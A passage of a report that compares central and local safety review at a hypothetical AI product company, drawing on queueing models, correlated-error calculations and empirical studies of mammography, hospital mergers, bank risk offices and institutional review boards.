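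A Dutch study cited in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) estimated that two readers working this way catch 83% of cancers. If that also held for the 99,013 mammograms, there were about 840 cancers, and the first readers found 73% of them. On that assumption, the second readers found only 36% of the cancers the first had missed, while equally skilled and fully independent readers would have found 73%. This is a rough estimate that combines two studies, but it suggests that even readers who cannot see each other's decisions miss many of the same tumours, perhaps because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. The "copies half the time" row is about equally bad for unsafe products, with the second reviewer catching 40% of the first one's false passes instead of 80%.

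Seeing the first decision may make things worse. In the Dutch study, the share of cancers caught fell from 83% to 76% when the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues found a weaker effect among 1.1 million women in England. When the first reader called back a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. But an all-clear from the first reader had no such effect, and the cancer detection rate hardly differed. This is mildly reassuring for safety review, where a copied approval is more dangerous than a copied alarm. The screening centres mostly chose one method or the other, though, so differences between centres may explain part of the result.

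Those readers at least looked at the mammogram itself. The evidence on nurses who check each other's medication is more discouraging. The systematic review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes one observational study in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour had influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before looking at what the first nurse did. A headquarters reviewer could likewise examine the robot before reading the robot team's file, so that she can draw on both her own findings and the team's.

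A second reviewer can also change how the first one behaves. Sah and Stiglitz show that sensible reviewers set a lower standard in a hierarchy than in a polyarchy, because they know someone else will check or has already checked. Suppose each of Ardley's two reviewers lowers their standard and passes 95% of safe products and 40% of unsafe ones. Together they release 8 unsafe products and block 93 safe ones, which is barely better than the result from one reviewer who knows nobody else will check.

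### Waiting for a reviewer

Suppose now that each of Ardley's five product lines has one reviewer. A review takes a week on average, and each reviewer is busy 80% of the time. If s is the average length of a review and ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, the average time from submission to decision is

T = s / (1 − ρ).

This gives 1/0.2 = 5 weeks, of which four are waiting. Cases wait this long even though the reviewer is idle a fifth of the time, because cases arrive irregularly, some reviews take much longer than others, and the reviewer cannot carry over free hours from a quiet week to a busy one.

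If Ardley moves the five reviewers to headquarters and gives them a single queue, no reviewer is ever idle while another line's case waits. For n reviewers the formula becomes

T = s + C·s / (n(1 − ρ)),

where C is the probability that all of them are busy when a case arrives. Mathijsen (2017), in *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems*, sets out the standard expression for it. With a = nρ, the average number of reviewers at work,

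C = (aⁿ/n!) / [aⁿ/n! + (1 − ρ)(1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!)].

Here n is 5 and a is 4, so C is about 0.55 and T is about 1.6 weeks. Pooling the reviewers cuts the average time by more than two thirds without increasing anyone's workload.

Both formulas assume that cases arrive at random and that review lengths follow an exponential distribution, meaning most reviews are short and a few are very long. The second formula also assumes that any reviewer can take any case equally well. This is doubtful for unrelated products, because someone who has spent years on radiology software will need time to understand a warehouse product. The table shows what happens if unfamiliarity makes every review in the pool longer, while the separate reviewers still take 5 weeks.

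| Extra time per review in the pool | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.6 weeks |
| 10% | 88% | 2.4 weeks |
| 18% | 94% | 4.8 weeks |
| 20% | 96% | 6.6 weeks |
| 25% | 100% | Grows without limit |

Pooling loses its advantage at just over 18%. Waiting times rise so steeply because longer reviews leave reviewers with less spare time, so backlogs take longer to clear.

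The 18% limit depends on how busy the reviewers are. If they were busy only half the time, separate reviewers would take 2 weeks per case, and pooling would still be faster until unfamiliarity made reviews about 48% longer. Headquarters could also hire a sixth reviewer. With reviews 20% longer, this would cut the average from 6.6 weeks to about 1.7. Headquarters could therefore avoid a five-week delay by paying one more salary, provided it notices the problem and gets the money.

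Research on other kinds of queue mostly supports pooling when there is enough capacity. *Chasing Tails* (2026) models customers who decide whether to join a queue. When demand was at or below capacity, the pooled queue had the shorter average wait in all 27 comparisons. When demand exceeded capacity, separate queues had the shorter average wait in 15 of 18, because too many people joined the pooled one. Ardley product teams usually have to join the queue, so the second result may matter less for them.

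Pooling can also fail for reasons other than unfamiliarity. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* compared pooled and separate queues in a hospital emergency department between 2007 and 2010. When each doctor had their own queue, patients' average stay was 17% shorter and their wait 9% shorter than under a pooled queue. Interviews and observation suggested that doctors with their own patients took more responsibility for moving them through the department. A central safety reviewer who never sees the same product twice may have less reason to chase a missing test result than the toy line's own reviewer. That is speculation, but the hospital result is a reason not to rely on the formula alone.

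### Sending only the difficult cases to headquarters

A single queue also works badly when some reviews are very long and others very short, since a small change to the chatbot may wait behind a month-long review of the robot. *Optimal Partition for Multi-Type Queueing System* (2021) notes that separating the fast cases can then be quicker overall, even though some reviewers will be idle more often. According to *One at a Time?* (2026), Saghafian and colleagues showed that a separate fast track in emergency departments can shorten the wait for patients with minor problems.

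It may also be better to give the difficult cases to a few specialists. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models who in an organisation should learn what when it is hard to find the person who can solve a given problem. In the model, front-line workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the exceptional ones to specialists. The specialists don't spend their time on routine cases, and the workers don't have to learn things they would rarely use. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a related model to the earnings of American lawyers and estimated that working in such hierarchies raises the industry's output by at least 30%. That estimate covers only output, whereas safety review also has to avoid mistakes.

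Suppose Ardley has grown to 2,500 cases a year, counting every new product, feature and model update as a case. Of these, 5% (125) are high-risk. A member of each product team sorts the cases, and together the sorters catch 90% of the high-risk ones, so about 112 go to headquarters for full review and about 12 go down the light route. If the sorters also send up 10% of the low-risk cases by mistake, headquarters has about 350 cases to review. If each case takes one reviewer a week, and reviewers are busy for 40 weeks of a 50-week year, headquarters needs nine reviewers. It would need 63 to review every case.

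If all 112 high-risk products sent to full review were unsafe and reviewers passed 20% of them, as in the first calculation, about 22 would get through. That is nearly twice the 12 that the sorters missed, so Ardley might do better to improve its full reviews than its sorting. If the sorters caught only 70% of the high-risk products, though, 37 or 38 would go to light review, and improving the sorting would become the priority.

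Headquarters would find it hard to tell which situation it was in. The light route has about 2,150 cases, and the 12 high-risk ones look like the rest on paper. If headquarters gives a full review to a random 5% of the light route, it has only about a 46% chance of finding at least one of them, so finding none would not show that the sorting works. For a 95% chance, it would have to review about 22%, or 475 cases, which is more than its whole ordinary workload.

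Product teams can't refer a hazard to headquarters if they haven't noticed it, and dangerous cases often look routine, such as a software update that makes the robot restart a little faster after a jam. Ardley could partly avoid this by choosing which cases to refer based on facts that need little judgement, such as whether a product can move, spend money or talk to children. This would send more harmless cases to headquarters, but it wouldn't depend on the team recognising the hazard.

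### One mistake in forty products

Suppose Ardley now has 40 products, all of which run on its model and obey instructions hidden in pictures. A reviewer checking a product for this hazard has a 5% chance of missing it. Ardley can use 40 reviewers, one per product, or one reviewer at headquarters who examines the model once and applies the finding to all 40. The average number of products in which the hazard goes unnoticed is 40 × 0.05 = 2 either way, but the probabilities of the possible outcomes are very different.

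| Outcome | 40 independent reviewers | One common reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of products with a missed hazard | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of missing it nowhere | 13% | 95% |
| Chance of missing it in more than five products | 1.4% | 5% |
| Chance of missing it in all 40 | Practically zero | 5%, or 1 in 20 |

The common reviewer usually does better, but one time in 20 it makes a shared mistake, meaning one error that affects many products at once. If the harm adds up across products, the two designs are equally good. The common reviewer is worse if 40 simultaneous failures do more than 40 times the damage of one, for example because Ardley's engineers can't repair everything at once and its customers have no safe product to switch to. The separate reviewers are worse if a single weak product is enough to let an attacker into the company's systems, because they leave at least one weak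 product 87% of the time.

The separate reviewers have another advantage if they talk to each other. On average 38 of them find the hazard, and a warning from any of them could alert the two who missed it. Ardley would then miss the hazard only if all 40 did. But the toy team would have to tell the coding team what it has found, and 39 other teams would spend time on every false alarm. A common reviewer who misses the hazard has no colleague to correct her, and Ardley may learn of it only from an accident.

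However, forty reviewers in forty product lines are not necessarily independent, because they may all use the same test pictures. If those pictures have a 2.5% chance of being useless against this hazard, and other mistakes bring each reviewer's total chance of missing it to 5%, an average of 2 reviewers will still miss it. But there is now a 2.5% chance that all forty miss it, so decentralising would leave Ardley with half its original risk of a total miss.

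People can also be a common cause of mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz considered a hierarchy in which the person at the top appoints both their own successor and their subordinate. It is more likely to end up with two competent people, or with two incompetent ones, than an organisation in which each of two managers appoints their own successor. They also found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) that managers' quality varies more over time in a more centralised system. If one head of safety hires all of Ardley's reviewers, a bad choice of head could raise every reviewer's error rate together.

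A central review could still be better if headquarters can afford a more skilled tester. If the tester has a 2% chance of a miss instead of 5%, the average number of products with a miss falls to 0.8 and the chance of a miss on all 40 falls to 1 in 50. It would help more if each product's own line also reviewed it independently. If the central and local reviewers each have a 5% chance of a miss, and their misses are independent, the average falls to 40 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.1 products.

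### What a company would have to measure

A real company would need to know its reviewers' error rates. Accident records would take too long to reveal these, but the company could slip products with known faults into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they pass. It would need many such products, because a reviewer whose true pass rate for faulty products is 20% could easily pass anywhere from 9% to 31% in a test of 50. False blocks are harder to count because a blocked product never goes on sale, so it has no safety record. Other reviewers would have to re-examine a sample of the rejected products without knowing the first verdict.

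The company would also need to know how often the second reviewer catches what the first missed, which it can measure by looking at the planted products that the first reviewer passed. The overall rate of agreement doesn't measure this, because two reviewers can agree on most products simply when most are safe. For shared mistakes, the company would have to list the tests, data, software and advisers that supposedly separate reviewers have in common, then work out how many products an error in any one of these would affect.

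Waiting times are easier to measure. The company could log when each case arrives, when someone starts on it and when they finish, separately for familiar and unfamiliar products. A month-long trial in which reviewers swap product lines would show whether unfamiliarity adds 5% or 50% to review time, although some of the increase would disappear with practice. The company should also check the quality of those reviews, because a reviewer under time pressure may finish an unfamiliar case on time by looking at less of it.

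Somebody has to choose how many safe products the company should be willing to hold back to stop one unsafe one, because that number can't be measured. The people who might be hurt will usually not take part in the choice. In the first calculation, the better rule changed when the number passed 11.

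## Statistical studies of diversified companies and distant headquarters

The calculations for Ardley used invented inputs. Researchers have used real data on share values, plant pollution and hospital deaths to study how well headquarters manages units that are numerous, dissimilar or far away. They compare companies with different structures, or the same units before and after a change, so each study has to deal with other possible explanations for its result.

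This year's profit may be higher if reviewers release a dangerous product than if they hold it back. Evidence about profit or investment can therefore show whether headquarters staff understand the company's units, but not whether they protect people from harm those units could cause.

### Market value, investment and growth

The longest-running debate is about the "diversification discount", the finding that investors value companies in several industries at less than the sum of their parts. *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (Berger and Ofek, 1995) estimated what each part would be worth as a separate company. Suppose a company sells $600 million of toys and $400 million of robots a year. If a typical toy company is worth its annual sales and a typical robot company is worth twice its annual sales, the parts should be worth 600 + 800 = $1,400 million. If investors value the whole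 company at $1,200 million, the discount is about 14%.

Berger and Ofek found that diversified companies lost an average of 13% to 15% of their value from diversification between 1986 and 1991. The loss was smaller when the parts belonged to the same broad industry. They attributed some of it to overinvestment and to divisions subsidising one another. This looks like evidence that headquarters manages unrelated businesses badly. A headquarters that can't refuse money to a weak division might also struggle to block that division's product releases.

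But companies choose to diversify, and the ones that do may have been worth less to begin with. A company with poor prospects in its own industry has more reason to try another. *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (Campa and Kedia, 2002) used three statistical methods to allow for this choice, with data on the business segments that companies reported between 1978 and 1996. The discount shrank with each method and sometimes became a premium.

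Acquisitions create a similar problem. According to a research digest from CFA Institute (2002), an association of investment professionals, business units typically trade well below the benchmark for their industry before a larger company buys them. The buyer then appears to trade at a discount even if its headquarters has done no damage.

The discount may also reflect faulty measurement. Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, replaced the companies' own reported segments with business units built from census records of individual sites. The same sample showed a discount with the reported segments but a premium with the census units. In another paper that year, Villalonga matched diversifying companies with others that had looked about equally likely to diversify, and the discount disappeared. Matching can only use recorded characteristics, though, so the two groups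 may still have differed in other ways.

Hund, Monk and Tice argue that the standard calculation itself creates the discount. Most single-industry companies are smaller than diversified ones, and smaller companies tend to be worth more per dollar of sales. In the invented example, if toy and robot companies of the right size were worth 0.8 and 1.8 times their sales, the parts would be worth $480 million + $720 million = $1,200 million, and there would be no discount.

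*Does diversification destroy value?* provides evidence on the other side by looking at changes that companies did not choose. It measures a company's diversity by how much investment differs between the industries it operates in, so a company can become more diverse simply because its competitors in one industry start building factories. Company value tended to fall when this happened. Diversification may therefore reduce a company's value, but 13% to 15% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

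Distance from headquarters is easier to study because it can change for reasons that have little to do with the company. *Proximity and Investment* (Giroud, 2011) combined American census data on manufacturing plants with records of domestic flights from 1977 to 2005. In 1986, for example, Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began flying there directly from Boston. Managers in Boston who had a plant in Memphis no longer had to change planes in Atlanta.

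Giroud compared the change at plants like this one with the change over the same period at plants that had not gained a faster route. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a national boom. His sample had about 1.29 million yearly observations, and new routes shortened the journey to 10,533 plants. Investment at those plants rose by 8% to 9% and productivity by 1.3% to 1.4%. The effect was statistically significant only when the round trip became at least two hours shorter.

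The main threat to this result is that airlines may add routes to places that are about to grow anyway. Giroud controlled for yearly changes in each region and each company, but an airline could still have added a route because of good news at a single plant. He found no rise in investment before the new routes opened. The result also held when he counted only routes that came from an airline merger or a new hub, or only journeys whose last leg to the plant had not changed. Few studies of company structure have such a convincing design.

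The gains were larger where managers at headquarters had less time to spare, which fits Aghion and Tirole's account of an overloaded boss. They were also larger in the earlier years, before email and video calls were common. An Ardley reviewer can now inspect the coding agent from anywhere, but would still have to travel to see how the night shift treats the robot. Giroud's results don't show that such visits make a plant safer, since managers who know a plant better may invest in either machine guards or faster machines.

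Headquarters can also leave decisions to the plants. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, asked whether this helped in the 2008 financial crisis. Local control might help in a crisis, because conditions change quickly and local managers' knowledge becomes more valuable, or it might hurt, because headquarters may need to impose painful cuts. They used data on firms in ten rich countries and on business sites in the United States.

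Firms that had delegated more power to local plant managers before the crisis outperformed centralised ones in the industries the crisis hit hardest. In a 2017 version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues estimated that differences in decentralisation accounted for about 15% of the variation in countries' economic growth after the crisis.

These firms had chosen their own structures, and those with better local managers may have delegated more, so the managers' ability could explain part of the result. Aghion and colleagues ruled out some other explanations, including managers' fear of bankruptcy, and accept that decentralisation is the wrong choice in many environments. Their result supports Hayek's link between local knowledge and rapid change, but it concerns a fall in demand. A fault in a shared model is a different kind of emergency, because one person at headquarters could withdraw the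 model from every product at once.

### Pollution and nuclear safety

Pollution is closer to safety review because it can harm people who don't share in the company's profits. Critics of large corporations have long suspected that managers care less about a town they don't live in. Grant, Jones and Trautner tested this in *Do facilities with distant headquarters pollute more?* (2004), using the toxic emissions that American chemical plants must report to the government.

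Plants with distant headquarters had higher emissions on average. But once Grant and colleagues allowed for the quantity of chemicals on site and other influences, these plants emitted no more than the rest. Their emissions depended largely on the surrounding community, and were significantly lower in places with more associations, churches and informal meeting places such as cafés, perhaps because neighbours there could put more pressure on the plants.

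Adjusting for the quantity of chemicals is reasonable when measuring how carefully a plant handles them. It is less reasonable if companies choose to put their most hazardous processes far from headquarters, because the adjustment then removes part of the effect of distance. People living near the plant are exposed to the total risk. Similarly, Ardley could report that its robot causes few injuries per hour of use while selling it to warehouses where it should not be used.

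Two related studies are less favourable to remote control. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of American facilities after the government added chemicals to the list they had to report. Facilities close to headquarters reduced their emissions more than distant ones. The rule applied regardless of a company's structure, so this is a better test than comparing average emissions. But companies chose where to put each plant, and those near headquarters may have been easier to clean up.

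Grant and Jones (2003), in *Are Subsidiaries More Prone to Pollute?*, found significantly higher emission rates at chemical plants that were subsidiaries, even after adjusting for several other factors. One possible reason, which Grant and Jones describe as a fear among scholars, is that parent companies put less pressure on subsidiaries because they don't have to pay for the harm the subsidiaries do. If that is the reason, better information at headquarters would not solve the problem. The same caution applies as before, because a company may set up a subsidiary to hold its riskiest plants.

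After America's electricity markets were restructured, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Critics feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with the others before and after the sales, again using a difference-in-differences design. Several measures of safety improved at the sold reactors, which also generated more electricity.

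Hausman's summary of the work for general readers is more cautious, describing safety as no worse and possibly better. The plausible reason it gives is that safety incidents are costly for an owner selling power in a competitive market. This supports the theoretical point that headquarters protects the public better when harm to the public also hurts the company.

The sales changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of central management. Reactors got new owners and lost their regulated prices, and Hausman notes in a 2011 version of the study that supporters expected benefits from consolidation as well as deregulation. A company that runs many reactors can compare them and move experienced staff between them, but the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this. Reactors are also much more alike than AI products such as robots and chatbots.

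Any measure of safety that relies on people reporting their own incidents has a further problem. Bizet (2017) studied significant safety events at French nuclear stations and concluded that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely but did not make them take more care. A closely monitored station could therefore appear less safe than one that hides its mistakes. If Ardley's headquarters started visiting the robot team every month, a rise in reported near misses might reflect better reporting rather than more danger.

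### Patients after hospital mergers

A hospital bought by a chain usually gets a more distant headquarters, and researchers can count deaths, which are hard to hide. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) is a large American study. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) covers rural hospitals, and *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* (Bayindir, Busse and Schreyögg, 2026) covers hospitals in Germany. *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration* (Wang, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) covers a single hospital in Brooklyn.

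| Study | Acquired hospitals | Comparison hospitals | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu and colleagues | 246 | 1,986 | Down 0.03 percentage points, not statistically significant |
| Jiang and colleagues | 172 | 266 | Larger falls after merger for heart attack, heart failure, stroke and pneumonia |
| Bayindir and colleagues, heart attack | 125 | 821 | Down 1.24 percentage points |
| Bayindir and colleagues, stroke | 121 | 830 | Down 0.43 percentage points, not statistically significant |
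| Wang and colleagues | 1 | None | From 2.6% to 1.9% of patients, before adjustment |

The first and third results in the table conflict less than they appear to. Beaulieu and colleagues measured the 30-day death rate among all admitted Medicare patients, which averaged about 6.5% at comparison hospitals. Their margin of error ran from a fall of 0.20 percentage points to a rise of 0.14, so a large overall effect is unlikely. The German result is a fall of 1.24 points in deaths among heart-attack patients, about a tenth of their 12.8% death rate. Heart attacks are a small part of a hospital's work, so a real improvement there could be too small to detect in an average across all patients.

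Patient satisfaction at the acquired American hospitals fell by the equivalent of a move from the 50th percentile of hospitals to the 41st. The drop came mostly from purchases by chains whose own patients were already unhappy, and purchases by highly rated chains brought no matching improvement. This suggests that bad practices may spread from a headquarters more easily than good ones, though Beaulieu and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

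The study also found that acquired hospitals improved on a set of recommended procedures, such as steps in the care of heart and pneumonia patients. Nearly all of the improvement, relative to other hospitals, came before the purchase, so anyone who simply compared results before and after it would have wrongly credited the new owners.

In Germany, the benefit probably came more from money than from oversight. Insurers there pay fixed prices, so a struggling hospital can't raise its charges to buy equipment. Acquired hospitals became 6.6 percentage points more likely to have a cardiac catheterisation laboratory, where doctors can open blocked arteries. Stroke care depends more on coordination between specialists, and deaths from stroke did not clearly fall. Bayindir and colleagues could not establish why each hospital was acquired, so they can't rule out that buyers picked hospitals that were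 about to improve.

The Brooklyn hospital is the only one of these cases where the researchers describe in detail what the new headquarters did. NYU Langone Health, the academic system that bought it, replaced part-time clinical leaders with full-time ones and installed its own patient-record system. It set the same quality targets as at its other hospitals, eventually including targets for deaths and infections, and displayed results on shared dashboards. Local leaders were responsible for meeting the targets and could choose projects to suit local problems. This arrangement is fairly close to what this report calls hub and spoke.

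The death rate rose just after the merger and then fell over the next three years. Wang and colleagues work for the system that bought the hospital. They adjusted for the earlier trend but had no comparison hospital. New leaders, software and medical services all arrived together, so nobody can tell how much the shared targets contributed. The early rise may have been temporary disruption, which would be a reason for Ardley not to reorganise its review just before a major release.

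### Risk offices in banks

Banks had central offices for limiting risk across many businesses long before AI companies did. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how strong and independent these offices were at American bank holding companies, which own banks and often other financial businesses. For an earlier version of the paper, they collected the information by hand for the 74 largest listed holding companies and combined it into a Risk Management Index.

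Companies with a higher index before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which is the danger of rare but very large losses. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was followed by lower tail risk and higher profits. At least in banking, a powerful risk office did not seem to reduce profits.

A cautious board could produce the same pattern by appointing a powerful risk officer and also telling its bankers to lend carefully. The effect of the board's caution would then be wrongly attributed to the risk officer. In the earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in caution. They also adjusted for chief executives' pay incentives and for the possibility that risk affects the controls as well as the reverse. Their results could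 still be misleading if a bank became more cautious and strengthened its risk office in the same year.

The study compares stronger risk offices with weaker ones, not central offices with local ones. If the result is right, it supports giving Ardley's central safety office enough power and independence to challenge the product lines, but it doesn't show that the office should take over their reviews. An average also hides individual failures, such as the Wells Fargo scandal, in which staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for.

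### Why the reviews themselves are missing

A researcher would need records of who examined each product, what they found, what they decided and whether they were right to judge safety review directly. None of these studies has such records, so they use ownership, distance, delegation or the standing of a risk office as a proxy. A company can let plant managers run production while headquarters decides every safety exception, so even a good measure of decentralisation could misrepresent how the company reviews safety.

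The outcomes also reflect both how dangerous the work is and how well somebody reviews it. A chemical plant with excellent reviewers and large tanks may release more poison than a careless plant with small ones. False blocks, such as a useful treatment that an overcautious headquarters refused to introduce, don't appear in the outcomes.

The bank study is the closest match to a developer with unrelated products. It examines an office that oversees several kinds of business, is supposed to be independent of the people making the sales, and exists to prevent large losses. Each company in the diversification studies probably has businesses that differ more from one another, but those studies measure only what investors will pay. The hospital studies measure harm to patients, but hospitals treat the same diseases and can copy each other's methods, which a toy team and a radiology team mostly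 can't do.

Even so, banks have an advantage over Ardley. A bad mortgage and a bad trade both lose money, so a bank's risk office can add up the losses and set one limit for the total. Ardley's headquarters would have no common unit for a missed tumour, a crushed hand and a child who has confided in a toy. A bank also bears much of its loss itself.

Ardley could learn more by running its own experiment. It could move release approval to headquarters for one product line at a time, choose the order by lottery, and compare each line's false passes and false blocks with those of the lines still waiting. The lottery would avoid the flaw in most of the comparisons above, because Ardley could not choose to start with a line that was already in trouble. But with only five product lines and few serious accidents, the experiment could run for years without a clear answer unless Ardley also counted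 near misses and planted known faults for the reviewers to find.

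## Measured comparisons of central and local review in medical research and software

Medical research comes closer to supplying the missing records, because central and local committees have reviewed the same studies, and researchers have compared their decisions, timed their reviews and interviewed their members. Software companies have published less, but Amazon and Google have explained why their central teams could not keep up with full reviews and how they responded.

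### From one board per hospital to one board per study

A clinical trial in the United States needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits and checks that people will understand what they are agreeing to. The board can demand changes to the protocol, the written plan of the study. If it refuses approval, no official at the hospital can overrule it.

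Hospitals and universities mostly ran their own review boards, and thousands of these were set up over about 40 years, according to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*. When trials began to run at many hospitals at once, each hospital's board did its own full review of the same protocol. Jerry Menikoff argued in 2010 that this might endanger participants as well as waste time, because it spread responsibility across so many boards. His concern resembles the behaviour of Sah and Stiglitz's reviewers, who relax their standards when they know somebody else will check.

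Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*, trace central review back to 2001, when the National Cancer Institute set up a central board for its late-stage treatment trials. Since January 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, has required a single board for most multi-site studies it funds. According to *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, a similar federal rule took effect in 2020 and covers most federally funded multi-site research.

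These rules move the right to approve a study to one board. Each hospital is still responsible for how its staff carry out the research and for the welfare of participants there, as Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*.

### One protocol, many verdicts

Local boards often disagree about the same study. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one quality-improvement study through 14 American boards. Twelve approved it by the quicker procedure for low-risk research, while two called a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites had to document each participant's consent, so any two sites picked at random had a 36% chance of having different rules on consent.

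*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* describes a study that split boards in other countries in similar proportions. Of 62 boards, 47 wanted a full meeting, and 44 of 60 were willing to waive consent. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because countries have different laws. But the boards' decisions may have affected which hospitals' patients the study covered. Of the hospitals that took part, 82% had a board that would waive consent, compared with 47% of the hospitals that did not take part.

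Defenders of local boards say that differences like these reflect each community's values. Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, interviewed 46 leaders and members of boards at 34 institutions. All of them preferred local review, but none gave a clear example of two communities with different values. The differences they described had more to do with the chair's personality, a few vocal members, or a past federal audit that had frightened people at the institution.

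Central boards also differ from one another. One chair in Klitzman's study trusted the central board for adult cancer trials but refused to use the one for children's trials, because its consent forms were full of complicated charts and medical jargon. A single board would have removed all the disagreement among Patel's 14 sites even if its decision on consent was wrong, and every site would then have shared the mistake.

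### Speed and cost

Most evaluations of central boards have measured speed and cost. Klitzman mentions a study that found central boards saved time, staff effort and money but that did not assess the quality of their reviews. His group says in a later paper that the few studies of central boards on the National Cancer Institute's model also looked only at efficiency.

Repeated local reviews can be expensive. *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research* describes two Australian studies. In one, a national evaluation of hand hygiene, approvals cost about A$348,000, or 38% of the budget. Staff spent a quarter of their time on approvals preparing the original ethics application and the rest on repeat applications. One review body wanted 30 paper copies, more than 7,000 pages in all, of an application it knew another body had already approved. In the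 other study, approvals took 2% of the budget, so the first figure is probably not typical.

The evidence on speed is less consistent. The European figures in the table come from *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, and the figures for children's devices come from *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials*. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* covers 48 facilities run by the US veterans' health service.

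| Study | Arrangement | Typical time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Brain injury, Europe | Local board only | 50 days |
| Brain injury, Europe | One central approval for the whole country | 98 days |
| Brain injury, Europe | Central approval, then extensive local reviews elsewhere | 189 days |
| Children's device, US | Shared board, first hospital | 11 months |
| Children's device, US | Shared board, later hospitals | About 1 month |
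| Veterans' facilities, US | Local approvals, first phase | 255 days |
| Veterans' facilities, US | Local approvals, after an experienced coordinator joined | 94 days |

In the European study, central approval of any kind took 138 days, significantly longer than local approval. But only ten centres used local approval alone. Different countries also used different routes, so the gap may reflect national bureaucracies more than centralisation. One approval in Serbia took a day, while a centre in Britain waited 535 days.

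The device trial suggests another reason for the conflicting results, which is that centralisation can reduce the total work while making everyone wait longer to begin. The same paper gives two months as the average for approval elsewhere, so five hospitals that applied to their own boards on the same day could all start after about two months, although five boards would have done the work. Under the shared board, nobody could start for 11 months, but the later hospitals needed very little further review. The 11-month wait may have been bad luck, since the paper cites other research in which shared boards reviewed industry-sponsored trials in a fifth of the time local boards took. Ardley would face the same trade-off with a new version of its model. A single review at headquarters would replace five separate ones, but if it ran late it would delay all five product lines.

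Much of the delay happened before any board saw the protocol. In the study by Patel and colleagues, researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and the boards took 14 days to approve them. At the veterans' facilities, most of the wait was for separate research committees, and the ethics boards added only two to four weeks. Hiring one experienced person to manage the applications accounted for most of the fall from 255 days to 94. Before reorganising its reviewers, a company whose central review seems slow should find out how long its product teams take to submit a complete file.

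Researchers were still arguing about the American rule in 2026. Min-Fu Tsan had claimed that it ended delays from multiple boards. Pearce (2026) replied in an opinion piece, *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, citing a trial in which the median time from the first planning call to central approval was 216 days. This shows that a central board can be slow, but not that local boards would have been faster, and some of that time was probably spent preparing the application. Pearce also wants to loosen ethics review for dying patients in general, so he is not neutral. He cites a separate project that cut one review process from 63 days to about 19, which suggests that boards can sometimes save a lot of time by changing how they work.

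### What a central board finds hard to learn

In *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies*, Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues (2019) interviewed 103 people at 20 boards that review research for many sites. They asked what such a board needs to know about each site and how it finds out.

Some of this knowledge concerns the participants. One drug study required a high-fat diet with meat but no fish, and many local participants were Catholics who would not eat meat on Fridays. A payment of $100 means little in San Francisco but might pressure a poor person in Mississippi into joining a risky study. A board also needs to know about the hospital, including which drugs its pharmacy can supply, and about the people who will run the study there.

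A local board's knowledge of the researchers seems hardest to replace. One chair of a local board kept a mental "turkey list" of colleagues who were careless or liked to take shortcuts, and said none of this would reach a central board. A researcher with a long record of breaking the rules can submit a file that looks fine. Someone at the hospital might warn the board by telephone, but would probably be less willing to put the warning on an official form.

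Local boards can also notice when a sound protocol is planned for an unsuitable site. In Klitzman's earlier interviews, a board member described a study of parenting skills for young mothers who had no family to help them. The researchers planned to run it at a private hospital that accepted only paying patients, so the mothers most likely to benefit would never have heard of it. The protocol met almost all the requirements, but the board knew the hospital and asked the researchers to advertise in public clinics as well.

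Central boards try to recover knowledge of local conditions with forms, questions and staff who liaise with each site. A widely used standard form has only three questions about local conditions, two of them about state law. Some boards require much more. One requires a senior official at each site to sign off on the researcher, and another has compliance officers at every site who audit ongoing studies. Board members also look up the researchers' credentials online and look at the clinics on online maps.

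This works only if the sites cooperate. Some regularly send useful comments, and others hardly ever reply. Klitzman and colleagues recommend extra questions, including how many other studies the researcher is managing. Ardley's headquarters could ask its product lines a similar question, since a team preparing three releases in the same month may check each less carefully. But headquarters has to know what to ask, and medical boards are still working this out. According to *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, published in December 2024, federal policy required boards to consider "local context" without making clear what it meant.

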